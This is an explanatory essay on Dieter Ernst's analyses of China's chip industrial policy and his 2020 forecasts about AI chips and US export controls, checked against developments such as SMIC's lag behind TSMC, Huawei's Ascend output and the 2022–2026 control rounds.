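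Ernst (2015), in *From catching up to forging ahead*, examined the new policy through official documents and interviews with industry experts in China. He was most interested in the government's shift from paying companies subsidies to buying shares in them. The government said it would not interfere in management, and professional fund managers would choose the investments for a "national team" of chip firms. He saw this as a real move towards the market, though still within a tradition of state control.

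In a 2016 article for the magazine *Solid State Technology*, Ernst cited Hua Capital, which managed part of a separate Beijing city fund. Its chairman, Chen Datong, had co-founded Spreadtrum and owned 34 American and European patents. Such managers knew the industry, but Ernst could not see how they could carry out the government's plans when they were also supposed to maximise profits. He also feared that local governments would build too many factories, since they cared mainly about local growth. Chen expected a large number of mergers and acquisitions in China over the next ten years. He thought many would fail, but that Chinese firms would gain experience from them.

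Ernst was also unsure how much security mattered. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, Chinese officials talked about security constantly, and Ernst wondered whether they were mainly trying to win support for more funding. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2019), in a journal of the US International Trade Commission, states more firmly that the Chinese government considered its reliance on foreign chips a significant security weakness.

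In 2016, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. American companies supplied 43 percent of the inputs for ZTE's handsets and network equipment. Ernst warned that such measures might lead China to buy from South Korea and Taiwan instead, and to promote its own chipmakers more aggressively.

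## What did he say about AI chips and US export controls, and what has happened since?

In his 2020 report on China's AI chips, Ernst asked whether new American restrictions would cripple the country's AI industry or push it to make its own chips. For his fieldwork, he studied three large companies (Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu) and a small group of "unicorns", start-ups that investors value at more than a billion dollars. Two short articles followed the report that spring.

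### Why China was exposed

AI needs data, algorithms and computing power. As Ernst pointed out, most research on China's AI strategy emphasised its huge data sets and assumed that China could always buy chips abroad. He thought this research overlooked the strategy's weak point, its reliance on foreign chips. Better chips let a company improve its AI faster, so a country that loses access to them may fall further and further behind.

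He traced the problem to differences in how the two countries had developed AI. In the US, ideas moved among universities, start-ups in California and Massachusetts, and a large network of projects funded by the Defense Department. American companies could also hire the best graduates of American universities, many of them Chinese.

China started later, and its AI research stayed mostly in universities and public institutes. Some of it was at the frontier, but little reached industry. In *Gap in AI chips between China and US may be larger*, a review of the report, Schneider (2020) noted that Ernst partly blamed the legacy of Soviet planning, under which enterprises met production targets and left research to national institutes. Two of Ernst's contacts at consumer AI companies said some public researchers consulted for them on the side.

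Chinese companies meanwhile built applications for their large home market, using their data and many low-cost graduates. Imported chips let them prosper without investing in advanced research. In Ernst's earlier theory, Asian suppliers learned from foreign companies because those companies needed them to improve. China's AI companies were customers rather than suppliers, so no foreign company needed them to learn how to make chips.

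### What China could design but not make

Ernst found that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu could all design sophisticated AI chips. Alibaba had bought C-Sky Microsystems, one of China's more promising chip designers, in 2018. But according to the industry experts Schneider cited, only Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, could compete as an equal with the American leaders. The start-ups mostly designed chips for inference (running a finished AI model), which is technically easier than training.

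Fabrication was the harder problem. Even HiSilicon had its most advanced chips made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading manufacturer of other companies' designs. In an April 2020 South China Morning Post article, *China may forge ahead of the US in AI chip race*, Ernst wrote that China's largest equivalent, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), was more than three years behind in leading-edge manufacturing. In June he reported that industry experts expected SMIC to need a decade to catch up with TSMC. He added that China would need "years" to become fully independent in designing and making the best AI chips.

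He did think a Chinese newcomer might do well as innovation in chips shifted from fabrication to design and to packaging, in which manufacturers join several finished pieces of silicon into one device. Overall, though, he expected China's AI chip industry to have "islands of technological excellence" alongside deep weaknesses.

### Why he thought both sides would lose

By mid-2020 the US had made it very hard for Chinese investors to buy into American companies with sensitive technology, and had put Huawei and leading AI start-ups on the Entity List. In April it restricted sales to companies with known links to the Chinese military. In May it also required any foreign manufacturer to get a licence if it made chips for Huawei with American equipment or from designs made with American software. The main target was TSMC's chipmaking for Huawei, and chipmaking was where China was weakest.

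Ernst had no doubt that the restrictions would slow China down. But he thought they might hurt the US even more, because Huawei would turn to European and Asian suppliers and try harder to make its own components. American companies would then lose their reputation as reliable suppliers. According to Schneider, China accounted for 67 percent of Qualcomm's revenue, 57 percent of Micron's and 49 percent of Broadcom's. American chip companies spent nearly a fifth of their revenue on research, so a large loss of sales would eventually mean less research.

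In the South China Morning Post, Ernst advised the US to return to a policy that supported the rule of law in international trade. As he had in 2011, he wanted China to protect foreign companies from having to hand over technology. In June he also urged Chinese leaders to end the rivalry between government agencies, get universities and companies to share more knowledge, and combine innovation, industry and trade policy in a single strategy. He asked both governments to stop assuming that one could advance in AI only at the other's expense.

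This advice contains some tension, because American officials who feared Chinese AI were unlikely to welcome a better organised Chinese chip policy. Ernst could ask for both because he believed AI research everywhere depended on international cooperation, which "America First" and Chinese self-sufficiency would each damage.

His 2021 paper, *Supply Chain Regulation in the Service of Geopolitics*, extended the argument to the Biden administration, which was reviewing America's supply chains to protect the country's technological lead and national security. Ernst discussed this change in policy as a return to economic nationalism. He also cited Jiang Jinquan, the head of the Chinese Communist Party's policy research office, who considered China's technology sector too vulnerable to disruption. The paper examined Chinese plans for new chip standards, a subject Ernst had studied for more than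 a decade.

Ernst is not known to have published anything on the US export controls of October 2022 or later. The judgements he made in 2020 can be compared with what has happened since, but it is unclear whether he still holds them.

### Did the restrictions come step by step?

In June 2020 Ernst thought the US might tighten its restrictions gradually, because American companies and research universities would resist a single massive push. He wrote that decoupling, the separation of US and Chinese trade, investment and knowledge networks, was real but remained "porous and meandering".

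At first, US restrictions went further than that. The number of Chinese companies on the Entity List rose from 130 in 2018 to 532 in 2022, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Then, on 7 October 2022, the US stopped designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, described the new policy as a landmark.

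Ernst's description fits later events well. Nvidia kept selling slightly slower chips to China, which the Commerce Department found were nearly as good for training AI models. The department therefore extended the controls in October 2023, and again in December 2024 and January 2025, as CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* recounts. *Silicon Showdown*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), reports that the December round targeted 140 Chinese companies. Triolo argued in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that a policy meant for a few critical technologies had gradually spread to large parts of the chip industry.

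Export control policy changed direction several times in 2025. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes how both governments used export controls as bargaining chips. In June China agreed to license exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, and the US agreed to lift its newest controls and license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. In late September the US widened its rules again to cover affiliates of companies on its restricted list. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, thought China's rare earth controls had frightened Washington into a truce. Ernst had expected resistance from American companies and universities to hold decoupling back, but much of the restraint seems to have come from Chinese retaliation.

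The rules also had large gaps. Chinese developers could rent American chips in data centres outside China until November 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted such remote access (Kurland 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), the new rule also added licence requirements for five countries where there was a high risk of chips being passed on to China. The same month, the department put Megaspeed on the Entity List. The Singapore company was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

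### Will SMIC catch up within the decade?

The experts' ten years end in 2030. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (August 2024) put China about five years behind in high-volume manufacturing of leading-edge processors. Ernst had put SMIC "more than three years" behind in 2020. The two estimates may not be directly comparable, but they give no sign that the gap was closing.

A more direct measure is transistor density, the number of tiny switches a manufacturer can fit into a given area of a chip. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a twofold lead through 2030, because SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light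 to print circuits on silicon. China has built a prototype of such a machine, but it had not yet produced working chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China's growing technological ambitions*.

The experts were very probably too optimistic about SMIC. But they spoke before the US tightened its controls in 2022, and couldn't have known how little equipment SMIC would be able to buy. The result is better evidence that equipment controls work than that the experts misjudged Chinese engineers.

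### How independent has China become?

Ernst's forecast that independence would take years was too vague to be easily proved wrong, but it was right about the difficulty. Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and that about a third of them will depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. This memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data very quickly. Half of the chips will use a slower kind that Chinese factories can supply, and only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

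Huawei's total output will provide less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

Ernst was right that packaging offered an opening. Huawei plans to make its chips four times as powerful by 2028, but SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20 percent, so most of the gain has to come from using larger pieces of silicon or putting more of them in each package. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting up to 8,192 of them in one system. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei competes best with Nvidia, so it may be one of Ernst's "islands". But Nvidia is improving its packaging too, and it starts with much better silicon.

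Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows the effect of all this. It is one of China's largest, with up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated from satellite images that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, so chips are the main constraint.

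Chinese AI companies have also been slow to switch from Nvidia chips. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on them when Blablová and Rahman wrote *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

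Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips, as Epoch AI notes, but they still choose Nvidia's when they can get them. Huawei designed one version of the Ascend 950, which makes up half of its 2026 output, for a single stage of inference. Inference is the easier task, and most Chinese start-ups were already working on it in 2020.

### Who has paid for the restrictions?

Ernst's warning that the US might suffer more than China has not come true for AI chips. Huawei lost 30 percent of its sales in 2021, according to the Lowy Institute, while Nvidia has more orders than it can fill. When uncertainty about the rules held up sales of its H200 chip to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved the factory capacity to newer chips that OpenAI, Google and other American companies had ordered, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). Ernst was writing more than two years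 before ChatGPT set off the boom in demand for AI chips, and if that demand fell, the Chinese market would matter more again.

His warning holds up better for less scarce goods. In August 2026 the US-China Business Council surveyed members in technology, manufacturing and other industries about export licence delays. Some 82 percent of the companies with delayed products said a Chinese or other non-American supplier could take the order, according to Imran Khalid's *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026). The council represents companies that want to sell to China, so it has an interest in the answer, but this is the loss of trust in American suppliers that Ernst predicted.

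### The arguments over controls today

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, bases its case for export controls on the scarcity of advanced chips. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and in November 2025 its chief executive said demand was about three times what it could produce. A new factory takes years to build. Older chips such as the H200 use the same scarce production capacity as the newest ones, so each chip that goes to China leaves one fewer for the US and its allies. CNAS adds that even a chip sold for harmless purposes frees other computing power in China for harmful ones.

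This argument is strong while the shortage lasts. TSMC expects supply to meet demand in 2027, although the head of the memory maker SK Hynix thinks the memory shortage could continue until 2030. Once American companies can buy all the chips they want, the case will depend on what China might do with more computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a CFR analysis, points out that China needs chips that are both good and plentiful, because the computing power behind a leading AI model has grown about fourfold a year since 2018, and that controls on equipment limit both. That point would still apply after the shortage ends.

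The opposing case is mostly about how long controls can work. Wessner, writing for CSIS in September 2026, accepted that they delay China, but wanted to limit them to specific targets and combine them with sustained investment in American innovation. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the arrangement through which the US and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged allies to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. The comparison supports Ernst's view that such barriers are porous, though SMIC's case suggests that even porous controls can cause a long delay.

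Much of this dispute is factual, and the most important question is whether controls make China's own chip industry grow faster. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, replies that Xi Jinping wanted self-reliance before the controls existed. In 2020, Ernst had said much the same about the Chinese government. But the controls did change companies' incentives. Schneider quoted a blogger who observed that private Chinese firms had been happy with American chips until the restrictions sent their orders to domestic suppliers, which could then spend the revenue on research.

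Estimates by Rhodium Group, a research firm, show how much depends on this. They give American computing power as a multiple of what Chinese firms can use:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese firms renting from US cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls, well enforced | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If Chinese production grows at the same pace under both policies, strict controls give the US a larger lead in 2030. But if it grows quickly only because of strict controls, the US lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would still give the US a much larger lead in 2027.

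The value of a temporary lead is also partly a factual question. As Rhodium Group explains, Anthropic and others argue that AI may soon build its own successors, which would make the next few years decisive. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, saw this as a normal step in AI development. Ernst didn't discuss the question in his 2020 articles.

Agreeing on forecasts would not settle every disagreement. Ernst judged the restrictions by their effects on trade, companies and research, and in his two articles he did not estimate what China's armed forces might gain from better chips. FDD argues that the US should deny China advanced AI technology, in large part because China wants to use it in its armed forces. Someone who gives security this much weight could accept all of Ernst's points about economic costs and still want the controls.
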